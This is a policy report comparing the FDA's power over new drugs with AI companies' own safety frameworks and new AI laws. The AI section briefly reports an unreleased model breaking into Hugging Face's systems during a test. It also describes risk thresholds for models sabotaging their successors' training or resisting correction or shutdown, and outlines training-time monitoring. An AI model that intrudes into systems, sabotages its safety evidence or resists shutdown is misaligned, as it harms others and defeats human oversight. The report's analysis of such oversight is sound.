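# Who decides whether to go ahead: the FDA's power over new drugs and AI companies' power over their own models

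## How the FDA decides whether a new drug may go forward

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees the testing of new drugs. A company must notify the agency before it gives an unapproved drug to its first volunteer, and it may not sell the drug until the agency approves it. No American agency has comparable power over artificial intelligence (AI). The companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models mostly decide for themselves whether a model is safe enough to train further, use inside the company or release to the public. In both industries, the developer knows the product better than any outsider does and stands to earn money if it goes ahead.

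A gate is a point in development where work must stop until someone decides that it may continue. The person or body whose decision opens or closes the gate is the gate-holder. Power over a gate has six parts, and different people can hold different parts:

1. who sets the test, meaning what the developer has to show and how firmly;
2. who produces the evidence;
3. who sees the evidence, whether in full or only as a summary;
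4. who can refuse (a refusal that the developer cannot override by itself is a veto);
5. what happens by default, if nobody acts;
6. who can stop the work later, once the gate has opened.

American drug companies produce nearly all the evidence on their own drugs. The FDA reviews that evidence and can refuse to let a drug go forward. A company may start a first trial in people if the FDA does not object within 30 days, but it cannot sell the drug until the FDA approves it. Congress gave the FDA these powers gradually, largely after drugs had harmed people.

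### Testing in three phases

The federal rules on human trials (eCFR, *Investigational New Drug Application*) generally divide the testing of a new drug into three phases. In phase 1, researchers give the drug to people for the first time, usually 20 to 80 patients or healthy volunteers. They raise the dose, watch for side effects and measure how the body handles the drug. In phase 2, they run controlled trials in patients with the disease, rarely more than several hundred, to see whether the drug seems to work and which short-term side effects are common. Phase 3 trials enroll from several hundred to several thousand patients and must provide enough evidence to weigh the drug's benefits against its risks and to write instructions for doctors. The phases usually run in order but can overlap. The sponsor, the party responsible for the trials, is usually a company when the aim is to sell the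 drug, but it can also be a university, a government agency or a single doctor.

### Thirty days before the first volunteer

A hypothetical company has made a gout pill, G-17, and tested it on rats and dogs. It has not needed the FDA's permission so far, because the trial rules exempt drugs intended only for laboratory work and research animals. To give G-17 to people, the company must file an investigational new drug application (IND). Legally, an IND is closer to an exemption than to a license. While it is in effect, the company may ship the drug for trials without the marketing approval it would otherwise need.

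In the IND the company describes its plan for the coming year: why it wants to study the drug, which disease it will study, what kinds of trial it will run, roughly how many patients will take part, and what severe risks it expects based on the animal results. For each study it attaches a protocol, a detailed plan that gives the dosing scheme, the criteria for admitting patients and the tests doctors will use to monitor them. A phase 1 protocol can be short and needs full detail only on points critical to safety. The company also describes what is in the drug, how it makes it and how it checks purity. It includes an investigator's brochure, which gives the doctors running the trial a summary of the drug's known effects and risks. If the drug has been withdrawn from sale or trials in any country for reasons of safety or effectiveness, the company must name the country and give the reasons.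 It also commits to having an institutional review board, an ethics board for research on people, approve each study and continue to review it.

The FDA relies heavily on animal results at this stage. For each toxicology study that mainly supports the safety of the trial, the company must submit a full table of the data as well as a summary. It must also name the people who evaluated the results and concluded that the trial was reasonably safe to begin, and state where inspectors can find the records. The company therefore judges the trial's safety first, and the FDA then reviews that judgment and may ask for any other relevant information it needs.

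Under section 312.40 of the rules, the IND for G-17 goes into effect 30 days after the FDA receives it, unless the agency has told the company by then that it is putting the trial on hold. The agency may also clear the trial sooner. After 30 days without a hold, the trial may lawfully start once the ethics board has agreed to it, even if the FDA has not finished its review or sent an approval. The exception is research on emergency patients who have not given informed consent. A sponsor needs the FDA's written authorization to start such a trial, even if the agency misses its 30-day deadline.

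### Clinical holds

A clinical hold is an FDA order that delays a proposed trial or suspends a running one. The director of the FDA division that reviews the drug issues it, or someone does so on the director's behalf, and a telephone call is enough. Under section 312.42 the agency may impose a hold on a phase 1 trial for any of five reasons:

- the trial exposes people, or would expose them, to an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury;
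- the doctors named in the IND lack the training and experience to run it;
- the investigator's brochure is misleading, wrong or materially incomplete;
- the IND contains too little information to assess the risks;
- the drug is for a life-threatening disease, and the sponsor shuts out men or women who have that disease because the drug might harm their fertility or their future children.

The examples in FDA's *IND Application Procedures* include impurities that may be a health hazard, a product too unstable to last through the testing program, and a plan to dose every volunteer at the same time when the drug might cause a sudden and unpredictable reaction.

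In phases 2 and 3 the FDA can use all of these grounds and one more, that the plan or protocol is "clearly deficient in design to meet its stated objectives". It cannot use this ground against a phase 1 trial that is safe but scientifically weak, because its phase 1 review concentrates on the safety of the people in the trial. In the later phases it also considers whether the trials are likely to produce data good enough for a marketing decision. More grounds apply to trials without adequate controls, including a finding by the commissioner, the head of the FDA, that the trial would not be in the public interest. This ground leaves the agency a good deal of discretion.

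On day 26 the FDA calls the maker of G-17. The company wants to dose its volunteers for four weeks but dosed its rats for only two, so the animal data do not support the planned exposure. The agency must first try to resolve such a problem through discussion, unless patients face an immediate and serious risk. The discussion fails and the agency imposes a hold. It must send the company a written explanation within 30 days, by day 56. The company cuts the dosing to two weeks and, on day 70, files a complete response, meaning an answer to every point in the hold letter. The FDA then has 30 days, until day 100, to lift the hold or keep it, and must give its reasons either way. If the FDA misses that deadline, the trial still may not start, although before the hold it could have gone ahead without a reply from the FDA.

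A company must obey a clinical hold while it disputes it. The FDA's *New Drug Antibiotic and Biologic Drug Product Regulations Part 3* explained these procedures in 1987 and responded to commenters who wanted more protection for sponsors. One commenter accepted immediate holds where volunteers' safety and rights were at stake, but wanted every other hold to wait until the sponsor had exhausted its appeals, including a formal hearing. The agency replied that its reviewers have little time, because trials can begin 30 days after notice and sponsors can significantly change them once they are running. The current rules do not delay holds for appeals. A sponsor who disagrees with a hold can ask the agency to reconsider, take procedural complaints to an FDA ombudsman, or seek a meeting with the reviewing officials and their managers, where it may propose that the FDA consult outside experts. All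 of these options are within the FDA. If every trial under an IND stays on hold for a year, the FDA may declare the IND inactive, and after five inactive years it may terminate it.

A complete hold stops all the clinical work under an IND, and a partial hold stops some of it. MacroGenics, which develops the cancer drug lorigerlimab, paused enrollment in a phase 2 trial in gynecologic cancers after serious safety events, including one death related to the treatment, and notified the FDA. The agency then imposed a partial hold because of events in four patients, according to CancerNetwork's *FDA Issues Partial Clinical Hold on Lorigerlimab Trial in Gynecologic Cancers*. No new patients could join, but those already in the trial could keep taking the drug. The order changed little at first because the company had already paused enrollment, but MacroGenics could no longer resume it on its own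 authority.

### Moving from one phase to the next

One IND can cover several phases, and once it is in effect the sponsor adds trials to it by filing new protocols. The FDA therefore does not formally approve a drug's passage from phase 1 to phase 2 or from phase 2 to phase 3, though people often describe it as doing so. Under section 312.30, a new trial may begin once the sponsor has submitted the protocol to the FDA and the ethics board has approved it, in either order, with no new 30-day wait. The maker of G-17 could get its ethics board's approval for a phase 2 trial on a Monday, file the protocol on Tuesday and give a patient the first pill on Wednesday.

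The same two conditions apply to important changes in an ongoing trial, such as a higher dose, longer treatment, or the addition or removal of a control group. A sponsor may make a change before review only to remove an apparent immediate hazard to the people in the trial, and it must notify the FDA and the ethics board afterwards.

The FDA can impose a hold at any time, so a sponsor who files a protocol and starts the next day risks having the agency stop the trial a week later. Unless the FDA imposes a hold, its staff's comments on an IND are "solely advisory" under section 312.41, and the sponsor does not have to change its trial or reply.

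The meeting at the end of phase 2 is advisory in the same sense. One of its stated purposes is to determine whether it is safe to proceed to phase 3, but it is held at the sponsor's request, and under the rules, scheduling it is not meant to delay the start of phase 3. At least a month beforehand, the sponsor should send summaries of its earlier trials and its phase 3 protocols. The sponsor and the FDA then try to agree on the overall plan and the design of particular trials, and FDA staff record any agreement in minutes.

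Unless a significant scientific development intervenes, the FDA will presume that trials run according to the agreement recorded in the minutes are sufficient in objective and design for marketing approval. A sponsor who ignores the agency's advice loses that presumption and may spend years and a great deal of money on trials that the FDA then finds inadequate. The advice therefore gets much of its practical force from the FDA's power to refuse approval at the end.

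### What the FDA learns while trials run

The FDA can stop a trial that has become dangerous, but it usually relies on the sponsor to report the danger. If G-17 appears to have caused an unexpected death or life-threatening reaction, the company must notify the FDA within 7 calendar days of first receiving the information. For other reactions that are both serious and unexpected, it has 15 days from when it decides that the event qualifies for reporting. The 15-day rule also covers significant risks found in animal tests or other people's studies, and any clinically important rise in the rate of a serious reaction already on the list. Each year the company sends a progress report that lists every death in its trials, the cause, and every patient who dropped out in association with an adverse experience.

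A sponsor must report an event as a suspected reaction only if there is evidence to suggest that the drug caused it, and the sponsor is the first to judge that evidence. The FDA has two checks on a sponsor that judges its own drug too leniently. Its officers may inspect and copy the trial records of sponsors and investigators, under sections 312.58 and 312.68 of the rules. The FDA may also terminate the IND, which ends every trial under it. It may do this if the sponsor fails to report serious unexpected events promptly, or if the IND contains a false statement or a material omission.

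Termination normally takes longer than a hold. The FDA proposes it in writing, and the sponsor has 30 days to explain or correct the problem. If the agency rejects the answer, the sponsor can ask for a hearing. If continuing the trial would be an immediate and substantial danger to health, the director of the responsible FDA center terminates the IND at once, and any hearing comes afterwards.

### Permission to sell

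After phase 3 the default reverses. eCFR's *FDA Action on Applications and Abbreviated Applications* bars anyone from marketing a new drug before the date the FDA approves it. Until then, the maker of G-17 may not promote the pill as safe or effective, or test-market it. It may charge patients in a trial only with the FDA's written authorization, and only enough to recover its direct costs. The company therefore loses sales for every month the review takes.

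To get approval, the company files a new drug application (NDA). Congress set the general requirements that the drug be safe and effective for its intended use and that the company make and label it properly. The FDA decides what meets those requirements, using its scientific judgment to determine "the kind and quantity of data" needed for each drug.

The FDA also examines the data behind a company's summary. Section 314.50 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2016) requires an applicant to submit tables of individual patients' data from its main trials. The applicant must also submit the complete case report forms, which doctors fill in for each participant, for every patient who died during a trial or left it because of an adverse event. The FDA can request further forms. Its statisticians can use the patient data to repeat the company's analyses and try others that the company did not choose.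 Inspectors compare the submitted data with the clinics' own records at trial sites, and they visit the factories that will make the drug. If an applicant refuses them access, the FDA has legal grounds to refuse the drug.

If the FDA receives the NDA for G-17 on day 0, several clocks start.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 60 | The FDA decides whether the application is complete enough to review. If so, it files the application as of this day. |
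| About 90 | The company may meet the reviewers and hear which problems they have found so far. |
| 180 | The first review cycle ends, unless the FDA and the company agree on another date or the company submits a major amendment. |
| 240 | The statutory 180 days from filing run out. |
| About 365 | The FDA's target date for a standard application for a new active ingredient, ten months after filing. |

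In practice, the last of these dates governs most ordinary reviews of new active ingredients. Drug companies pay fees that fund much of the FDA's reviewing, and in return the agency accepts performance targets of ten months for a standard review and six for a priority drug. A drug does not go on the market just because the FDA misses its target.

At day 60, the FDA mainly checks whether the application is complete. It may refuse to file one that lacks, for example, required sections or a statement that the trials complied with the rules on ethics boards. After most such refusals, the company can ask for a conference within 30 days and afterwards insist that the application be filed. The FDA must then file it "over protest" and review it as it stands, but the company cannot force an approval.

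During the review, the FDA's staff are supposed to tell the company promptly about flaws that are easy to correct. They ordinarily hold major scientific objections until the end, because managers have to consider the application as a whole. On a hard question, the agency may consult an advisory committee, a standing panel of outside experts, but it does not have to follow the committee's recommendation.

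If the FDA will not approve G-17 in its present form, it sends the company a complete response letter listing the deficiencies. The company may then meet the reviewers to discuss what approval would require. It can fix the application and resubmit it, which starts a new review of two or six months depending on the extent of the changes, or it can withdraw the application. It can also dispute the science, ordinarily first with the division director, then with the director of the office above, and finally with the director of the whole center. It can also request a formal hearing and, after a final refusal, go to a federal court of appeals. The IND rules give a company no comparable right to a hearing when the FDA puts its trials on hold.

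The FDA keeps its power over a drug after approving it. It can withdraw the approval after giving the company notice and an opportunity for a hearing, and the health secretary can suspend an approval immediately if the drug poses an imminent hazard to public health. However, once G-17 is on sale for gout, a doctor may prescribe it for another disease without an IND, although the company may not promote it for that use.

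### How often the gates close

The FDA puts a small minority of new drugs on hold at the first stage. In a 2020 analysis of cancer drugs whose INDs arrived between 2014 and 2017, FDA researchers found that 75 of 956 products, or 8 percent, had been put on hold. Two thirds of those holds came before a phase 1 trial had begun, usually over safety, the starting dose, the plan for increasing it or the choice of patients. Awesome Capital (2024), a blog, reposted an article that gives these figures and a broader count that the *Wall Street Journal* obtained through a freedom of information request. That count averaged 557 holds a year from 2011 to 2016 and 664 a year from 2017 to 2021, then reached 747 in 2022. Between 2014 and 2021 the number of holds rose by 66 percent while applications for trials rose by 43 percent, so holds per application rose by about a sixth.

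The broader count gives the number of orders, not the share of drugs that the FDA stopped. Outsiders also can't easily check or extend it, because the public learns about individual holds from the sponsors' own disclosures, as Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* noted around 2023. The public may not learn that the FDA has stopped a drug, although the agency itself sees nearly everything about drugs in trials. The Pink Sheet report also found that holds on conventional drugs had reached a 12-year high while those on gene and cell therapies had fallen.

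The FDA refuses drugs much more often at the second gate, at least the first time a company applies. *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval* (Sacks, 2014) examined FDA reviews and letters for all 302 applications for new active ingredients that companies first submitted between 2000 and 2012. The agency approved half of them, 151, on the first submission. It approved another 71 after one or more resubmissions, for a total of 222, or 73.5 percent. For those 71, the median delay after the first refusal was 435 days. Uncertainty about the right dose was among the problems in 24 of the 151 applications that failed the first time.

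Nearly half of the drugs that the FDA first turned down eventually reached the market, while the other 80 had not done so by the time of the study. For the drugs that were later approved, the FDA was in effect requiring better evidence or a better application, which delayed them by more than a year. The study counts only drugs that companies chose to submit. A company that expects a refusal may drop the drug or run another trial first, so the veto probably affects more drugs than the FDA refuses. The cohort is also more than a decade old, and the FDA has since changed parts of its review process.

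### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The legal structure has changed little. The FDA last amended its rules on clinical holds in 2009 and on filing NDAs in 2016. But in the past two years the agency has changed how much evidence it asks for, how fast it reviews some drugs and whom it involves before the 30-day review begins.

The largest change is in how many pivotal trials the FDA expects, the trials a company mainly relies on to show that a drug works. For decades it generally expected two. In February 2026 it moved to one, according to BioSpace's *HHS debuts unprecedented initiative to restore American leadership in clinical trials*. In June it issued revised draft guidance on when a single rigorous trial may be enough, according to RAPS's *HHS and FDA propose clinical trial reforms to expedite drug development*. Congress did not have to change the statutory standard, because the FDA largely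 decides what evidence meets it and can loosen that requirement as well as tighten it.

Some reviews have become faster too. Under a voucher program that opened in 2025, the FDA aims to take one to two months to review selected drugs that serve national health priorities, as Fierce Biotech's *FDA opens national priority fast track* reported. In June 2026 the agency also clarified which manufacturing data a company needs for a first trial in people. Some companies had been submitting more than necessary, and FDA (2026) estimates that they could save 6 to 12 months by preparing only the required data.

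In *Expedited Investigational New Drug Pilot Program; Request for Information* (2026), the FDA also proposed that sponsors prepare INDs with "qualified research institutions", such as academic medical centers or contract research firms, which would advise on the protocol, the animal data and the manufacturing. It gave foreign competition as one reason, noting that China overtook the United States in its share of phase 1 trials in 2021. The FDA alone would still decide whether a trial may begin or goes on hold. It would review parts of the application as they become ready, and the 30-day clock would start when the last part arrives.

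Wicks (2026), in *FDA's Expedited IND Pilot Comes Into Focus*, a lawyer's account of an FDA webinar that August, describes the pilot as a change to what happens before the FDA's review clock starts. Advice at that stage is generally nonbinding, but FDA officials said they intend to "stay true" to what they tell participants. Wicks considers it unclear how far a sponsor can rely on that. How the agency will handle conflicts of interest is also unsettled, which matters because the FDA expects sponsors to pay the institutions directly once the pilot is over. The agency opened applications on September 15, and the first IND submissions were expected in 2027, according to BioCentury's *FDA moving fast on expedited IND pilot* (2026).

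The FDA had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026, after a mass departure of staff the year before (Bilodeau 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). When there are too few reviewers, an IND that nobody has had time to read closely still goes into effect on day 30, so the volunteers bear the risk. An NDA waits for review, and the delay harms the company and patients who might have benefited from the drug. A hurried division can also protect itself by putting an IND on hold for containing too little information, which moves the delay back to the sponsor.

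## How AI companies decide whether a new model may go forward

No AI company has to file anything like an IND. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, have written their own rules instead.

A safety framework is a developer's published rules on which model abilities require which safeguards, and who decides. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea in 2023. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopted the first framework that September, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve. Three of them, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, cover the leading American models.

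A new model goes through training, internal deployment and release. The company trains the model by running huge amounts of data through it on thousands of chips, then rewarding it for completing tasks well. Training produces a file of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. During internal deployment, staff use the model for work such as writing code or running experiments. The company then releases it to selected customers or to everyone.

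Under a typical framework, the company sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that triggers extra safeguards or a halt. It tests its models for that ability, and if one reaches the threshold, someone in the company decides whether the safeguards are good enough. Suppose, for example, that a company has just trained a model called R-9, and testers find that it can coach a biology undergraduate through making a known pathogen.

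### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, 2026. The policy is voluntary and covers only catastrophic risks. It has four thresholds:

- AI can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known kind of chemical or biological weapon that could do catastrophic damage.
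- AI can replace the scarce experts, perhaps a few hundred worldwide, whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon that could do as much harm as COVID-19.
- AI systems have enough access, responsibility and capacity for deception that they could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe more likely. Anthropic thinks this is most likely to arise first inside AI companies, where a model could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about its own safety.
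- AI can do the work of all Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs, or it dramatically accelerates AI progress.

Anthropic measures the acceleration in the last threshold by whether AI progress has doubled its earlier rate, so that one year brings as much progress as two used to. If developers normally gain a factor of 3 from more computing power and a factor of 3 from better methods each year, they gain 9-fold in one year and 81-fold in two. At the doubled rate, they would gain 81-fold in one year. The company must also find it plausible that automated research caused much of the acceleration, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still faster progress. Doubling each researcher's productivity would not be enough, because research also depends on computing power and other inputs.

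None of Anthropic's four thresholds concerns hacking, which OpenAI and Google DeepMind both track. A model whose only dangerous skill was breaking into computers could reach a threshold at either of those companies but not at Anthropic, although Anthropic may choose to assess other risks.

Anthropic does not fix in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Its staff test the model's behavior and dangerous abilities, sometimes with outside testers, and then argue from all the evidence whether it has crossed the threshold. In February 2026, the company concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the version of the research threshold then in force. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that ruling out that a model had crossed it was increasingly difficult and took more subjective assessment than the company would like.

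The company may also decide that it has met the threshold based on progress it expects but has not yet observed. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article, reports that Anthropic did this on November 10 in a filing for its planned share sale. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build. A day earlier, it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model had not met the threshold. Anthropic can therefore consider itself past a threshold that none of its released models has met, and it is unclear how far duties tied to particular models then apply.

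For each threshold, Anthropic's policy lists two sets of safeguards. The company plans to put the first in place whatever its competitors do. It believes the whole industry would have to adopt the second to keep catastrophic risk reliably low, and it does not promise to do so alone. It argues that if careful companies paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

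For R-9, the two sets are nearly the same. Anthropic would run classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests and answers. It would vet the trusted users it exempts from the classifiers, pay outsiders to look for ways around them, and protect the model's weights from theft. It expects these measures to meet the industry-wide standard too, but does not guarantee it.

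The industry-wide recommendation and Anthropic's own plan are much further apart for automated research. The recommendation includes security at roughly the fourth of five levels on a scale from the research institute RAND, meant to hold off most attacks by capable states. It also calls for controls that even the company's chief executive could not get around. Anthropic's plan includes ambitious security research projects, logs of all critical development work that AI systems search for trouble, and systematic tests of the models' behavior. Anthropic promises to work toward the recommended standard, but does not promise to meet it before continuing development.

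Anthropic compiles its evidence in a Risk Report every three to six months. Its experts draft the report and other staff criticize it. Then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment. They send their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up that can choose some of the company's directors.

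The board and the Trust normally learn of the decision after it is made. They must approve the report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose (marginal risk). In other cases, the board keeps its ordinary authority over the chief executive, but the policy does not require it to vote.

Outside review is required when a report covers a model past the research threshold and the public version omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. The officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can each determine that such information is missing. The Trust can also ask for a review at any other time, and it approves the choice of reviewers, who must have no financial interest in the company. The reviewers get a nearly complete report within a week of the board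 receiving it and are asked to publish their assessment within 30 days. They cannot block the decision, and their findings can come too late to affect it.

Until February 2026 Anthropic had committed to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. It now promises to delay in only two situations, both involving models past the research threshold:

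- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise applies in a close race against a careless competitor, when a company has the most to lose by stopping. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases too. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that in late November the company paused the general release of new advanced models.

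The chief executive and the officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The company must publish each new version by the day it takes effect. Staff can report breaches anonymously. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether it made the right decisions.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

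OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, last revised its framework in April 2025. In August 2026 it announced that it was rewriting the document, most of which dates from 2023, because the text no longer fitted its models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). In September it still rated a new model under the existing framework.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model rated High could make existing kinds of severe harm much easier, and one rated Critical could create new kinds. In cybersecurity, a High model can, for example, automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. In self-improvement,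 a model is High if, compared with 2024, it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would. It is Critical if it can fully automate AI research, or if it has for several months cut the time needed for a generation of model progress to a fifth of what it was in 2024.

OpenAI runs automated tests often, and a high score suggests that a model may have crossed a threshold. Staff can then order what OpenAI calls a deep dive, such as having experts try to misuse the model or running laboratory studies with volunteers. Staff put the results into a Capabilities Report and describe the protections in a Safeguards Report. Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of senior OpenAI staff, which judges how much risk remains and recommends to OpenAI's leadership whether the model is safe enough to deploy.

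OpenAI's testers would probably rate R-9 High for biology. The company could not release it until its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. The Safety Advisory Group would advise, but the chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, would make the final decision and could accept the remaining risk against the group's advice. A board committee can look into such decisions and ask for reports, and the board can reverse the decisions. OpenAI's board has more explicit power over individual models than Anthropic's policy gives Anthropic's board, though it has to step in on its own initiative.

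A Critical rating also applies during development. Under the 2025 text, OpenAI must halt development until it has worked out what safeguards would be sufficient at that level. The rule first mattered in August 2026, when the company suspected that Astra, a model still in training, was Critical for cybersecurity and paused part of its training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on September 1. The company tightened security during development, including stricter isolation and encryption of saved copies, and later released the model broadly with stronger protections against harmful hacking.

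OpenAI paused the work and decided when to resume it, whereas the FDA decided when MacroGenics's trial could fully resume once it was on partial hold.

OpenAI may also loosen its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities and no comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and find that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The Safety Advisory Group also reviews changes to the framework itself, and the leadership decides on them.

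### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in April 2026. The framework uses critical capability levels, at which a model without further safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The previous version covered biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and AI research. It also covered misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend and might resist correction or shutdown. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, reports that the 2026 update added a new set of capability levels and merged the sections on misalignment and AI research.

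Of the three frameworks, only DeepMind's has a threshold for manipulation. It covers models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, likely causing severe harm.

DeepMind uses early warning tests meant to show that a model is approaching a critical level before it gets there. When a model reaches an alert threshold, staff prepare a response. For misuse risks they write a safety case, an argument with evidence that the safeguards bring the risk down to an acceptable level. DeepMind would make R-9 generally available only after an internal governance body judged its safety case adequate. DeepMind's security must also be good enough to protect R-9's weights from theft. The 2026 version raised that standard for misuse risks, adding protection against insiders and well-funded groups other than states.

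The framework gives outsiders little part in the decision. The 2025 version named internal councils that could review and approve responses, including the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, which deals with risks from very advanced AI. The outside analysis calls the new governance section thin and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment. DeepMind consults external parties where required or appropriate, and it makes its own changes to the framework. Like the other two companies, it has made some commitments depend on what its competitors do. In the 2025 version, DeepMind warned that it might not adopt some of the measures if other developers did not.

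### Where the gates stand

OpenAI and DeepMind have their firmest checks at release. A model that has reached the relevant threshold is not supposed to be released until someone in the company accepts its safeguards. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can hold back any model, but the company does not time most of its Risk Reports to releases. When it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analyzed, it must also publish an analysis of that model.

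Internal deployment is harder to place, because a model can do harm before release. In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI had not been monitoring it because it had underestimated what the model could do, as Constantin reported. The three companies now treat internal use in different ways:

- Anthropic reviews models before internal deployment, according to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). If it determines that a model in internal use poses significantly more risk than those it has analyzed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of that finding. The model can already be in use.
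- OpenAI tests how well a model follows its intended goals and monitors it closely during internal use, as OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes. A Critical rating adds safeguards whether or not the company ever releases the model.
- Google DeepMind extended its safety cases in 2025 to large-scale internal deployments of models that reach its advanced levels for AI research, as Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, explained.

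OpenAI has the most explicit rule for stopping during training, the halt at Critical. Since August 2026 it has also required monitoring of all reinforcement learning, the reward-based part of training, for models at least as capable as its earlier model Sol. Classifiers check the model's output as it appears and are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. The monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost. Anthropic's officer approves relevant development decisions in light of the risk assessments, but the policy sets no fixed point at which a training run must stop. DeepMind looks for critical abilities throughout a model's development.

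These companies need no outside approval before they start a training run or use a model internally, and they have no waiting period like the 30 days before a first drug trial.

### What the law adds

GovAI notes that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on the companies' frameworks. They have mostly turned voluntary practices into legal duties and left developers to decide whether a model goes forward.

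California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since January 1, 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A model trained with fewer falls outside the definition, however capable it is. The law's main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarize their assessment of its catastrophic risks, and they must regularly send the state a summary of the risks from internal use.

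A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and the law protects employees who report serious dangers. The law does not give any state agency the power to hold back a model. The state can punish a company for breaking its published rules, but the company can change those rules.

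The companies do not necessarily include all their promises in the documents they write to comply with the law. Anthropic handles legal requirements that differ from its policy in separate compliance documents. OpenAI published a *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 for the California and European rules and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its own approach. A promise that appears only in the voluntary document may therefore have weaker legal backing. The law can also widen the range of risks a company covers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control, which are not tracked categories in the Preparedness Framework.

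New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers will have to publish and follow a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them, and the attorney general will be able to seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have barred a developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor and legislators removed that rule when they agreed on the final law, which gives New York no power to approve or refuse a model.

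The European Union's AI Act goes furthest. Its rules for developers of general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. The developer of such a model must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents.

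A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that has signed the safety part writes its own framework and decides whether a model's risks are acceptable, using criteria it has defined. If they are not, it must reduce them before going ahead. It sends the European Commission's AI Office a report on the model by the time the model goes on the European market, but does not have to wait for a reply.

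The Commission can act once a model is on the market. It can demand documents, have experts evaluate the model and ask the developer to reduce a serious risk. If necessary, it can ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's position resembles the FDA's after it has approved a drug, except that the Commission did not have to approve the model first. Its power to remove a model covers only the European market, so the developer could still offer the model in the United States and use it in its American offices.

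The White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary.

### The six parts of gate power

The table compares the FDA's procedure with the companies' own rules. The European Commission's powers, which apply to all three companies, appear only in the last row.

| Part of gate power | FDA | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the test | Congress sets the standard; the FDA decides what evidence meets it | The company; the board approves changes after consulting the Trust | The company; leadership approves changes on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | The company |
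| Who produces the evidence | The sponsor; the FDA inspects and reanalyzes it | Company staff, with some outside testers | Company staff, with some outside testers | Company staff, with some outside testers |
| Who sees the evidence | The FDA sees individual patients' data; the public sees much less | The board, the Trust and at least 200 employees see full Risk Reports; outside reviewers see nearly all in some cases; the public sees a redacted version | The Safety Advisory Group and leadership; the board on request; since November 2026, outside assessors working on site; the public sees published findings | Internal governance bodies; outsiders where the company considers it appropriate or the law requires it |
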